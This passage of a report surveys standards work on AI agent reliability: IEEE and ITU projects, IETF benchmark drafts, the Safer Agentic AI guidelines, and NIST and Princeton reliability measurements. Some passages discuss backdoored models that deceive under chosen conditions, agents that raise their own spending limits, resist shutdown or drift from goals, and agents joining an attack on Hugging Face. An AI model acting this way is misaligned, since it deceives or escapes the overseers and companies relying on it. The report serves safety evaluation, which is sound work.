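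For systems that show their reasoning to users, the standard could also require a usable record. Zhu and colleagues want unanimous medical recommendations to come with the evidence, the distribution of votes, dissenting arguments, changes between rounds and unresolved contradictions. An assessor could check a random sample of the stated observations against the original scans and notes. If software did the checking, the supplier should report the software's false alarms and misses on a sample in which failures are as rare as they are in use.

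Some steps are easier to check when a system takes actions as well as writing text. For example, a company could require its payment agent to retrieve the purchase order before paying any invoice above €1,000. The order database would record whether the agent had done so, regardless of how the agent explained its decision.

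## IEEE and ITU projects on AI agents

Between September 2025 and September 2026, IEEE opened at least 15 standards projects with "agent" or "agentic" in the title. It approved two of them on 10 September 2025: P3709, on agentic AI in general, and P3763, on digital identity in networks of collaborating agents (IEEE, 2025). A rule that a payment agent must retrieve the purchase order before it pays would belong in a standard on agents.

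Eight of the 15 projects are mainly about architecture, interfaces, identity or ways for agents to find each other. Four cover agents for a particular kind of work, such as managing knowledge or reducing food waste in schools. Three are about evaluation, and only one of those, P7022, clearly makes reliability a main subject. This classification is based on public scopes for ten of the projects and on titles alone for the other five.

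| Project | Approved | Purpose | Reliability or robustness in the scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3709 | 10 September 2025 | Framework and technical requirements for agentic AI | Neither |
| P3777 | 10 December 2025 | Benchmarks for agents | Robustness, as a possible dimension |
| P3933 | 12 February 2026 | Capabilities of agents for materials research | "Operational reliability", as something to monitor |
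| P3945 | 12 February 2026 | Architecture for agents in industry | "Reliable" operation, as an aim |
| P3931 | 26 March 2026 | Describing, registering and finding agents | Neither, although it covers fallback strategies |
| P3971 | 26 March 2026 | Connecting scientific agents and laboratory equipment | Neither |
| P7022 | 26 March 2026 | Trustworthiness of generative and agentic AI in companies | Reliability, with metrics |

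None of these projects has produced a standard yet. IEEE (2026) lists board decisions up to 17 September, and none concerns a finished text, modification or withdrawal for any of the 15 projects. The list does not include ballots, but a ballot is unlikely this early because the oldest projects are 13 months old. If P3709 moves as fast as the image-recognition standard IEEE 3129 did, IEEE will publish it in April 2027. At the pace of IEEE 7009, it would take until autumn 2032.

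More projects may follow soon, as IEEE's *21-Sep-2026 NesCom Agenda* (2026) includes proposals on the governance of autonomous agents (P1968), an "Internet of Agents" (P3225.05) and agentic software engineering (P4161). P4161 is worth watching because its title includes "harness engineering", and the harness around a model affects how reliably an agent completes long tasks.

Outsiders can still influence projects at this stage if they hear about them. In *The IEEE Computer Society Standards Activity Newsletter*, Galpin (2026), who oversees the society's standards work, wrote that newly approved projects would be looking for volunteers. Galpin also admitted that news of projects had spread by word of mouth, which made it hard to recruit people outside "a narrow pool of interest".

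### What the IEEE scopes cover

IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), P3709, sounds like the most general of the projects. Its scope, only two sentences long, covers a technical framework, commercial use and "specific technical requirements". Those requirements could limit an agent's errors or deal only with how its components fit together.

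P3945, IEEE's *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents* (2026), is much more specific. It builds on IEC 62264, an international standard for connecting factory systems with business software, and defines types of agents, their roles and how data flows between them. IEEE wants the standard to be "scalable, secure, and reliable", but its scope includes no measure of reliability. Separate projects cover messages between agents (P3945.1) and access to tools and data (P3945.2). IEEE (2026) later approved another project on the classification and maturity of industrial agents (P3945.3).

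IEEE's *Standard for Capability Requirements of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Materials Research* (P3933, 2026) requires agents to state their applicability domain and the limits of their data. An agent built for metal alloys, for example, would have to make clear that it doesn't cover plastics. This is a useful start, and every agent standard could use the same requirement, because a reliability claim means little without the conditions under which it holds. However, the scope doesn't require the agent to detect when a task falls outside its domain.

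IEEE P3931, *Standard for Agent Description, Discovery, and Registry (ADDR) Interoperability* (2026), is for directories in which one agent can look up another. Suppliers will register, update and revoke agents there, with digital signatures and version numbers. This could help a buyer check that the version in use is the one tested. IEEE P3971, *Standard for Interoperability Specification for Scientific Intelligent Agent Systems* (2026), covers only how scientific agents and automated laboratory equipment work together.

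P7022, IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence...* (2026), comes closest to the subject of reliable reasoning. It will define failures such as unsupported claims, contradictions, inappropriate tool use and tasks done in an unintended order, along with metrics for them. For example, if an assistant makes 1,000 factual claims about a company's holiday policy and the company's documents don't support 30 of them, its unsupported-claim rate is 3%. Other metrics include how often each kind of failure occurs in each class of task, which is more informative than one overall error rate.

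The drafters also plan requirements for tracing actions back to prompts and for passing low-confidence cases to a person. But the scope excludes "multi-step autonomous planning controls" and mechanisms that correct an agent's behaviour. A company could therefore use P7022 to find out that its agent often does tasks in the wrong order, but would have to look elsewhere for a way to stop it, perhaps in P7009.1, the project on interventions after anomalous behaviour. There is a reasonable argument for these exclusions, because a standard that prescribed how agents should plan might be out of date before publication, but they leave out much of what makes agents harder to control than chatbots.

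### P3777 and pass/fail scoring

IEEE's *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents* (P3777, 2025) will cover autonomous, collaborative and task-specific agents. Its drafters plan to define core metrics, test procedures and what testers must report. Under the scope, benchmarks "may include" robustness, efficiency, adaptability, ethical compliance and interoperability, so the drafters could leave robustness out.

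The scope also emphasizes "objective, binary evaluation measures wherever possible". In a binary measure the agent either passes or fails, which requires less judgement than most alternatives. Two people who mark an agent's work out of ten may disagree, but two testers who run a program to check whether a meeting is in the calendar will get the same answer.

Pass rates are also easy to compare and analyse. If an agent passes 95% of 200 independent tasks, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so another agent that passes 94% is not clearly worse. The 299-run test of a meeting scheduler also requires each run to be scored as a pass or a fail.

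The disadvantage of a pass rate is that it leaves out a lot. Suppose two agents each make 200 changes to a phone company's network, while a separate program blocks any command on a list of dangerous ones.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 190 | 190 |
| Tasks abandoned with a request for help | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks that cut off 40,000 customers for three hours | 0 | 1 |
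| Pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| Dangerous commands blocked during completed tasks | 0 | 12 |

Agents A and B have the same pass rate, but A's worst failure takes up perhaps half an hour of an engineer's time, while B's deprives customers of 120,000 hours of service.

The outage by itself is weak evidence that B is more dangerous, because a single outage had to happen to one agent or the other. The blocked commands are much stronger evidence. If both agents were equally likely to issue such commands, and the commands were independent, the chance that all 12 would come from the same agent is about one in 2,000. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, so a benchmark that records them can give a warning after far fewer tests. A plain pass rate counts tasks with near misses as successes.

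Pass rates also don't measure partial completion, which matters most in long tasks. An agent with 95% accuracy per step would complete about 0.6% of 100-step tasks without an error, and one with 90% accuracy would complete almost none. Both would probably score zero on a benchmark of 50 such tasks, although the first makes half as many errors per step. Partial credit would separate them, but it can overstate progress, because a network with new settings on only half its routers may work worse than an unchanged one.

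One remedy is to define success more strictly. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for health care AI counts a task as successful only if the agent reaches the right result without taking unsafe, unauthorized or policy-violating actions. CHAI also wants testers to report the steps the agent took, its compliance with policy and its safety, because "final success alone can hide risky intermediate behavior".

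P3777 could do this without giving up binary measures. Testers could answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent finished the task, whether it attempted anything unauthorized, and whether it caused irreversible damage. Together, the answers would separate A from B. The standard's reporting requirements will therefore probably matter more than its preference for binary measures.

### ITU's benchmark for agents

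ITU is working on the same subject as P3777. According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents* (2026), the draft Recommendation F.ACAIA-B will provide a framework for benchmarking agents' general capabilities and task performance. Its target date is January 2028, and its supporting members are Baidu and China Mobile. Only registered users can read the draft, dated 15 April 2026.

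The public summary doesn't mention reliability, robustness or safety. It describes assessment in a "consistent, reproducible, and comparable manner", but this applies to the test rather than the agent's behavior. An agent that succeeds on a random 70% of its runs can still get a reproducible score of about 70%.

In March 2025, ITU approved a broader document on agents, *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (F.748.46). It covers agents based on large pre-trained models. F.ACAIA-B would add a benchmark, much as an earlier Recommendation did for foundation models.

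ITU and IEEE could easily end up with benchmarks that give different results for the same agent. ITU (2026) opened its agent benchmark project, F.ACAIA-B, at a meeting in Spain on 1 May, five months after IEEE approved its own, P3777. The meeting agreed to notify IEEE's AI committee about a new project on generating time series, but it sent notice of F.ACAIA-B only to another ITU study group. The F.ACAIA-B editors may well know about P3777 anyway, but if they don't coordinate with its drafters, suppliers will be able to choose whichever benchmark makes their agent look better.

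### Two Internet-Drafts

In July 2026, staff at two telecommunications companies submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are individual proposals until a working group adopts them. Their headers list the IETF's Benchmarking Methodology Working Group, which makes them look more official than they are. Their file names begin with "draft-contreras" and "draft-han", whereas adopted drafts normally begin with "draft-ietf". Both expire in January 2027 unless updated, and both aim for "informational" status, so they would not become internet standards even if published.

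*Benchmarking Methodology for AI Agents in Network Operations* (Contreras, 2026) proposes tests for agents that configure, troubleshoot and optimize networks. The tester gives the agent a task with predefined success criteria in an emulated network or controlled testbed, records its sequence of actions and the outcome, and repeats the run several times because agents don't always behave the same way. The test report has to include the model version, settings, prompts, memory, tools, permissions and safety guardrails. This is good practice because a change to any of them can invalidate the result.

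The draft's measures of robustness include the share of failed tasks that succeed on a retry, the stability of results across repeated runs, and the success rate when inputs are incomplete, noisy, delayed or contradictory. Contreras also proposes a partial completion rate, which would help with long tasks.

These metrics don't measure severity. Contreras counts wrong outcomes, policy violations, unrecoverable errors and timeouts all as failures, so agents A and B would again get the same score. Retries also need care, because a failed first attempt may already have changed the network.

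The coverage metric is too generous. An agent gets credit for a type of task if it succeeds at least once during the campaign. An agent with a 10% chance of success per run has an 88% chance of earning that credit in 20 runs. A network operator who read only the coverage figure could assign an agent a task it usually fails.

The proposal is also unfinished. Contreras has not yet set the number of retries or the number and type of disturbances, and the section on security is empty. The boundary of the tested system is unclear because network controllers appear both as part of the system and as part of its environment. If a controller fails during a test, it is therefore unclear whether the failure belongs to the system or to its environment.

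*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pass/fail scoring much more extensively. It proposes 55 metrics, covering areas such as goal drift, emergency shutdown and resistance to hidden instructions. Each metric is a pass rate, and a test case that the agent doesn't answer in time counts as a failure. Separate pass rates give more information than a single one, but averaging them would lose that detail. With equal weights, an agent that failed every shutdown test and passed everything else would score 98%.

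### Whether to settle interfaces first

Most of the IEEE projects are about how agents connect to each other and to tools, and there are good reasons to start there. Connecting ten agents to 20 tools one pair at a time takes 200 connections, but a shared interface reduces that to 30. Interfaces are also easier to standardize than good judgement, because engineers can test whether a message has the right format, and they probably go out of date more slowly than test questions.

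Shared interfaces can also make agents safer. The program that caps a payment has to sit between the agent and the bank and interpret the agent's request. P3945.2 covers this kind of connection in industry and is intended to make it "auditable". With a common format for requests and logs, a company could use the same monitor for agents from several suppliers, and evaluators could run the same tests on all of them.

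The argument against these interfaces is that they make it easier to deploy agents whose reliability nobody has measured. MLCommons (2026), a consortium of industry and academic researchers that develops AI benchmarks, argues that existing agent benchmarks are not designed to inform deployment decisions, especially where errors could have severe consequences. Errors also compound when agents are connected in a chain, as they do when a single agent takes more steps.

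P3931's directories would let an agent rank others by performance metrics, but the project's scope excludes trust scoring. Without a common benchmark, a supplier could advertise "99% accuracy" based on its own easy tests. The drafters plan ways to detect misleading descriptions, but showing that an accuracy figure is misleading requires an independent test to compare it with.

The argument for standardizing interfaces first is therefore stronger for connections between agents and tools, where companies can add limits and monitors, than for directories that help unfamiliar agents find each other. Standards bodies can also work on interfaces and benchmarks at the same time. ITU's *Technical Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability* has a target date of December 2027, one month before the agent benchmark.

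Some decisions about reliability need to come early because interfaces are difficult to change once many products use them. A tool could report to the agent whether an action is reversible, offer a trial run, or report that a task is only half finished. Adding such fields to P3945.2 now would take little work, but adding them later would mean updating every tool and agent that already used the standard.

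## The Safer Agentic AI guidelines

IEEE has so far published only scopes for its projects on agents, but another group of experts has released detailed requirements. *Guidelines For Agentic AI Safety Volume 1* (Watson, Hessami and colleagues, 2024) maps the factors that make agents safer or more dangerous. The guidelines are free and cover matters that most of the IEEE scopes leave out, such as how an agent sets its own subgoals and when it should stop. They are not an IEEE standard, although the group's two leaders have both chaired IEEE working groups.

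### Who issued them

The Universal Ethics Community of Practice issued the first volume as a working paper in September 2024, under a Creative Commons no-derivatives licence. Anyone may copy and apply the text with credit, but they need permission to publish an altered version. This would apply to a standards committee that wanted to publish a version with pass marks added to the requirements.

The guidelines are linked to IEEE through individuals. Ali Hessami, a systems engineer, chairs the community of practice. According to CPDP's *Ali Hessami*, a conference biography, he also chaired the working group for IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns in system design, until the standard was published in 2021, and helped design IEEE's CertifAIEd ethics certification programme. Nell Watson, an engineer and ethicist, chairs the IEEE working group on telling humans and AI apart in communications and belongs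 to IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee*.

The website for Watson and Hessami's *Safer Agentic AI*, a book that expands on the guidelines, describes Watson as chair of "IEEE's Agentic AI Expert Focus Group". The Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Watson gives a similar title but does not connect the group to IEEE, and no IEEE page appears to confirm the connection. Xiaojia Song, not Watson, chairs the formal IEEE working group on agentic AI, which is drafting P3709. Watson's IEEE roles are good evidence of experience with standards, but they don't mean that IEEE has approved the guidelines.

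### Weighted Factors Analysis

A working group of 25 experts wrote the guidelines using Weighted Factors Analysis, also called the Weighted Factors Methodology. The experts first agree on an aim, here safer agentic AI. They name the factors that promote it (drivers) and those that work against it (inhibitors), and weight each by importance. They then break each factor down in the same way until it is concrete enough to act on.

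*Safer Agentic AI Foundations* (2024), an early version by the Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group, shows how the method works. In May 2024 the group had eight top-level drivers and seven top-level inhibitors. It gave the most weight to goal alignment among the drivers and to agents' growing capabilities among the inhibitors. Below these were 53 more specific factors, including 14 under security and 12 under goal alignment, but only one under transparency of reasoning and none under epistemic hygiene or goal termination.

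The method makes it easy to trace a requirement back to the danger it addresses. It also covers dangers outside the AI system, such as competitive pressure to release a product early. But the weights are based on expert judgment, not on counts of actual failures. An audit like Zhu and colleagues' study of medical agents, which measured how often each kind of failure occurred, would be a useful check on them.

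Sorting factors into separate branches can also hide conflicts between them. Goal adjustability, part of the goal alignment branch, lets people correct an agent's goals after it has started work. An attacker could use the same feature to replace those goals, which falls under the security branch, so an assessor has to consider the two branches together.

### From factors to duties

The group turns each factor into "Safety Foundational Requirements". Normative requirements are mandatory for anyone seeking certification, and instructive ones are recommendations. For each requirement, the group lists the evidence an assessor needs and who is responsible: the developer, integrator, operator, maintainer or regulator.

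This division of duties is useful because several companies often share control of an agent. A developer might build the shutdown mechanism, while an integrator checks that connected software can cope with a shutdown, an operator decides when to shut the agent down, and a maintainer retests the mechanism after an update.

The worked example in the May draft makes much less use of the division between duty holders. The Agentic AI Safety Experts Focus Group assigned all of the example's four goal alignment requirements to all five kinds of duty holder. If nobody can find a record of what an agent's training rewarded, the developer and the operator can each say the other should have kept it.

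The draft also had three certification levels, for low-, medium- and high-impact systems, with more requirements at each level. Assessors would score the evidence from 1 to 5, and the typical pass mark was 3. The September volume has neither the levels nor the score. Losing the score probably matters little, since a 3 meant only "Meets Baseline requirements". The levels were more useful because they matched scrutiny to the possible harm. Without something similar, an agent that books meeting rooms could face the same checklist as one that helps run an electricity grid.

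### Epistemic hygiene

Epistemic hygiene is the driver closest to reasoning reliability. The group describes it as practices for keeping an agent's information accurate and in its proper context. These include monitoring and logging, early warnings, revising beliefs when new evidence arrives, and detecting deception.

With good hygiene, the payment agent that read €4,800 as €48,000 would have recorded that the amount came from a single reading of a scanned invoice, and treated it as unconfirmed until it found the purchase order. When it saw that the two amounts differed, it would have corrected the error everywhere it had used the wrong amount. A log of the sources would also have let an auditor see which later decisions depended on that amount.

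The group proposes "canary models" to give early warnings. A company could run a weaker model on the same invoices and treat a rise in its errors as a sign that the invoices had changed. This helps only if the weaker model fails earlier than the main one and for the same reasons. The warning comes too late if a new invoice layout causes errors in both models on the same day.

Detecting deception is even harder. The group warns that an attacker can poison a model so that it deceives people only at a chosen time or under certain conditions, and expects finding such backdoors to be "a major challenge". An assessor can check that a supplier looked for backdoors, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there are none.

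The draft also lists the "Waluigi effect", in which a model makes an error, absorbs it into its understanding of the conversation and takes on a villainous role. Sinha and colleagues found good evidence that errors can lead to more errors, since most of the models they tested became less accurate after seeing wrong answers in their own record. The villainous role is more speculative. Either effect is a reason for engineers to remove known errors from what the agent reads next.

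### Transparency of reasoning

Under this driver, people should be able to see the rationale for an agent's conclusion, the path to it and the premises behind it. Under a related factor in goal alignment, the agent should report what it is deciding and why. The group hopes this will make hallucinations easier to spot.

The group recognizes that such an account may not match what produced the decision. It notes that the system itself translates its internal state into words and may do so inadequately, and that a model may simply report what the user wants to hear. These warnings are sensible, but they undermine the requirement, because an assessor would most easily check it by reading the agent's explanations.

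In the May draft, the only specific factor under this driver was "Logging of Internal Goals". Its description is about optimizing goals in light of new learning and doesn't specify what to log. A developer could log the agent's written plan, the subgoals passed between its components, or measurements from inside the model. Only the first two are straightforward to log, and neither necessarily shows why the agent acted. A record of the tools it used and the files it opened would be stronger evidence.

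### Staying within limits and stopping

The Safer Agentic AI guidelines call for a defined profile of parameters, rights and assumptions for safe operation, so that people can reliably detect departures from it and act. This is a broader version of the limits in a safety cage. The guidelines also allow AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but require human authority over the monitors because they may share a weakness and fail together. ISO/IEC recommend diversity between models for a similar reason.

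The factor on graceful shutdown addresses the harm that stopping a system can itself cause. It covers the consequences of a shutdown, communication with third parties, keeping the shutdown as local as possible and recording the system's state. Suppose a company stops its payment agent after 17 of 40 payments. Without a record of which ones went through, a restarted agent might pay the first 17 suppliers twice.

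The same factor allows for a kill switch that works even if the system resists. An operator may have to choose between an orderly shutdown, which leaves the agent running a little longer, and an immediate one, which may leave work half finished. An orderly shutdown is usually better for a confused agent, and an immediate one for an agent that is breaking into another company's computers.

Goal termination applies earlier, since the rules for stopping must be in place before the agent starts. They should define when a task is done and what happens if the goal becomes impossible, undesirable or contradictory. A goal such as "reduce late payments" has no clear end, unlike "pay invoices 101 to 140 by Friday", and an agent that keeps finding more to do has more chances to make mistakes. The group's fallback is "if in doubt, stop!" This helps when an agent detects that it is uncertain, but the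 agent that misread the invoice detected no uncertainty.

One requirement in the worked example calls for oversight and control of threats that emerge from the combined goals of large numbers of agents. This looks prescient, because two years later hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the only evidence required is that the supplier contributes to and adheres to "any" overarching control mechanism, so a supplier could claim to comply even if no such mechanism exists.

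### Would two assessors agree?

Another of the four requirements concerns instrumental goals, which are goals an agent adopts as a means to something else. A payment agent might decide, for example, that it could finish sooner by raising its own spending limit. The requirement is that someone identifies and communicates such goals, flags them for action and halts execution. Four of the 15 items on the evidence list fit it closely. Two imaginary companies could supply them like this:

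| Required evidence | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An exercise to set a suitable boundary of risk | Staff study a year of payments and choose €5,000 | A manager picks €1 million in a short meeting |
| A way to involve a person in setting subgoals | A clerk must approve the subgoal | A clerk has ten seconds to object |
| A specification of thresholds and traits for recognizing such goals | Covers large payments, new access rights and changed limits | Covers payments above €1 million |
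| A mechanism that flags a subgoal over the threshold and halts execution | Works in 98 of 100 tests | Works in the only test |

An assessor who checks only whether each item exists would pass both companies. One who checks the quality of the items would probably fail Company B and could cite the word "suitable" in the first item, but the other three items have no wording that would support or rule out that judgment. Assessors could also disagree about Company A, because no clause specifies whether two missed halts in 100 are acceptable.

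Small disagreements about individual items can lead to frequent disagreement about the overall verdict. Suppose all the items must pass, and each assessor accepts each item with 95% probability, independently of the other items and the other assessors. Two assessors would then reach the same overall verdict about 70% of the time on these four items, and about half the time on the full list of 15. Real assessors with the same training would agree more often, but that training would have to supply the criteria missing from the text.

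The lack of thresholds is partly defensible, because agents do such different work that one error rate would be too strict for some and too lax for others. But the guidelines could borrow ISO/IEC's rule for neural networks, which requires users to choose and justify a threshold before the assessment. A supplier might commit in advance to 299 test runs, each designed to lead the agent towards a forbidden subgoal, and count the test as passed only if the agent halts before acting in every run. The supplier would also have to report how often the halting mechanism stopped legitimate work, since an agent that always halts would pass this test.

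Most of the evidence on the list shows that a company has a mechanism, and much less shows how well it works. Tong and colleagues, who rank outcomes above process, would presumably object. Still, a company has to build a control before anyone can measure it, and the list is a decent reminder of what to build. Its attention to how agents break goals into subgoals is especially welcome because P7022, IEEE's project on trustworthy agents in companies, excludes controls on multi-step planning.

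### The book and the evidence of use

The first volume was a draft, and Watson and colleagues expected to release the full guidelines by November 2024. The framework on the book's website still has seven inhibitors but now has nine drivers. The driver added since May 2024 is responsible governance, which covers accountability, compliance and oversight.

The book is more for senior professionals than for assessors. Watson and Hessami have added chapters on power-seeking AI, conflict between agents and "Weighted Capability Governance". The last title suggests controls should grow with an agent's capabilities, which would restore some of what the group lost along with the three certification levels.

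*A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, an article from the book's publisher, Kogan Page, condenses the group's work into ten practices. They include testing an agent's boundaries adversarially, granting it the fewest permissions it needs and starting with low-risk tasks. The article claims that "the practices are proven" but cites no trial of them. Some have a good basis elsewhere. Limiting permissions, for example, is long-established advice in computer security. Others are more doubtful, such as the recommended routines for agents to check their own reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that such checks do not reliably help without outside information.

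The first volume reports no trial on a real system, and there appears to be no published account of a company applying the guidelines to an agent or of an independent team reviewing them. The book has a favourable foreword by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and an endorsement from David Luxton, who sits on IEEE's AI Standards Committee with Watson. Praise from respected colleagues is some evidence that the framework is sensible, but little evidence that agents built under it fail less often. The group says it has used the same method many times to produce standards and certifications, but this does not show whether the resulting criteria work.

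A first test of the guidelines could be inexpensive. Two teams could separately assess the same 20 agents, using only the guidelines, and compare their verdicts. If the teams mostly agreed, researchers could follow the agents for a year and check whether those that passed caused fewer incidents than those that failed.

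## NIST's evaluation guidance and the Princeton reliability measurements

A company that follows the Safer Agentic AI guidelines still has to find out how often its agent fails. NIST's guidance covers part of that task. Its AI Risk Management Framework makes reliability a foundation of trustworthy AI, and its January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, describes how to test language models and agents. Researchers at Princeton University have devised twelve measures of agent behaviour and tried them on models from three companies. They have asked NIST to include this kind of testing in the final version of AI 800-2.

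### Reliability as the base

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI 100-1) lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as security and fairness. Princeton University points out in its comment on AI 800-2 that one of these, "Valid and Reliable", is the base for all the others. For example, nobody should trust a loan system that approves an application on Monday and rejects the same one on Tuesday, even if it keeps its data secure and explains every decision clearly.

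The framework uses ISO/IEC's definition of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer directly to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people can disagree about whether it failed. It may also encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of demands for calculating a failure rate. The researchers therefore measure several aspects of behaviour rather than estimating the probability that an agent will run without failure.

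That is a sensible choice for a general assistant, although the 299-run test still works for an agent with a narrow job, such as the meeting scheduler.

### What the AI 800-2 draft advises

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released its draft evaluation guidance on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmarks, in which software gives a system a set of tasks and scores the results. It is intended mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI.

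The advice follows the order of an evaluation, starting with deciding what to learn and choosing benchmarks that measure it. The draft focuses on capability, though CAISI notes that many of the practices also suit other properties, such as robustness. CAISI describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice for high-stakes risks.

For the protocol, which comes next, CAISI wants evaluators to consider whether results are comparable between models and hold outside the test, what the test costs, and whether the setup brings out the model's best performance. It also advises them to document their settings, track results over time and look for bugs. CAISI treats one of these settings, the number of attempts at each task, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

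CAISI advises evaluators to account for chance when they report results, because the model might answer the same question differently next time and a different set of questions might have given a different score. It also advises them to share results for individual tasks, consider releasing transcripts, and qualify their claims.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, left agent evaluations out of its best-practice document and referred readers to AI 800-2 and the Princeton study, among other sources. NIST's report on statistics, AI 800-3, covers some of the same topics as AI 800-2 in more depth. In it, NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in a score.

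### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched a programme specifically for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the programme's three pillars: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. CAISI works on the programme with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation.

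NIST mentions reliability once in the announcement, when it warns that adoption could stall without interoperability and confidence that agents are reliable. No pillar is specifically about measuring reliability. The programme's page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes research on authentication and security evaluations. Reliability could still be covered in the work on industry standards, in which NIST plans to look for gaps and write voluntary guidelines.

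The Initiative began with consultations. NIST asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorization by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular sectors from adopting AI. It promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead".

The emphasis on identity and protocols resembles that of IEEE's agent projects. The Princeton group's reply to the security consultation, *RFC AI Agent Security*, argued that agents fail "even without adversaries". Checking a payment agent's identity would show which agent sent €48,000 instead of €4,800, but would not prevent the payment.

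### Two agents that are right 70% of the time

Princeton's main criticism of ordinary benchmarks is that very different agents can have the same average success rate. Suppose a tester runs every task five times with two agents. The steady agent always completes the same 70% of tasks and always fails the other 30%, while the erratic agent has an independent 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

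| Result | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 70% | 17% |
| Tasks completed in at least one run | 70% | 99.8% |
| Average consistency score from five runs | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The 17% is 0.7⁵. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both agents about 70% and could not tell them apart.

The last row uses the study's formula for outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the tester averages the scores over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

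With unlimited runs, the erratic agent would score 0.16. Its average is higher with five runs because some tasks happen to come out the same way every time. Even an agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, so testers should not compare scores from five runs with scores from 50.

The steady agent is usually easier to manage, because a company can identify the tasks it fails and give them to a person. But the erratic agent is more useful when someone can easily check the result and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer who can run automatic tests on its code could let it try five times and get a working program almost every time, but the same approach would be reckless for sending payments.

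### What the study measured

The February 2026 preprint covered more than 500 benchmark runs and 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The final version, for a machine learning conference in Seoul, covers 15 models released up to May 2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web or reading a spreadsheet. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks. The agents had to change bookings and issue refunds while following the airline's rules.

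| Dimension | Metrics | What the testers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Ran every task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions | Compared accuracy with and without each disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was, from 0 to 100 |
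| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Had another language model check the record of each run |

Robustness to rephrasing is accuracy on rephrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks as written and 68 when the requests contain typos and abbreviations, it scores 0.85.

The Brier score combines two aspects of confidence. Calibration measures whether an agent that claims 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time, while discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. For each task, the tester takes the agent's confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)². An agent that is 90% confident in a task has a squared error of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

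Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score to get an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

These dimensions don't cover what happens after a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps all four but adds "recoverability" and "governability" for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. For the payment agent, testers might measure how often the company recovers a mistaken payment and how quickly an operator can stop the agent.

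### What the study found

The main finding is that reliability has risen less than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The preprint had reported a similar result for models from 2024 and 2025.

The final version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from 2026. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a noticeable jump in accuracy for all four but only small reliability gains on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Models released after May 2026 may behave differently.

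In the tracker's table of 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, gives a much lower range for outcome consistency, 30% to 75%, but those figures predate a correction to the formula. The old formula gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. The earlier range is therefore, in effect, the share of tasks on which an agent always succeeded or always failed, and the difference between the two ranges is not evidence of progress.

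The confidence results are more worrying for anyone who wants an agent to ask for help when it is unsure. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but most agents remained severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent in the table scores 0.54. A rule to stop when in doubt would do little for that agent, because it is almost as confident when it fails as when it succeeds.

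Agents were also more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order in which they took them. Scores for types range from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for order from 0.58 to 0.78. Some of this gap comes from the formulas, because using different actions affects both scores, while reordering the same actions affects only the score for order. A different order may be harmless when an agent reads two files, but not when it issues a refund before checking the customer's identity.

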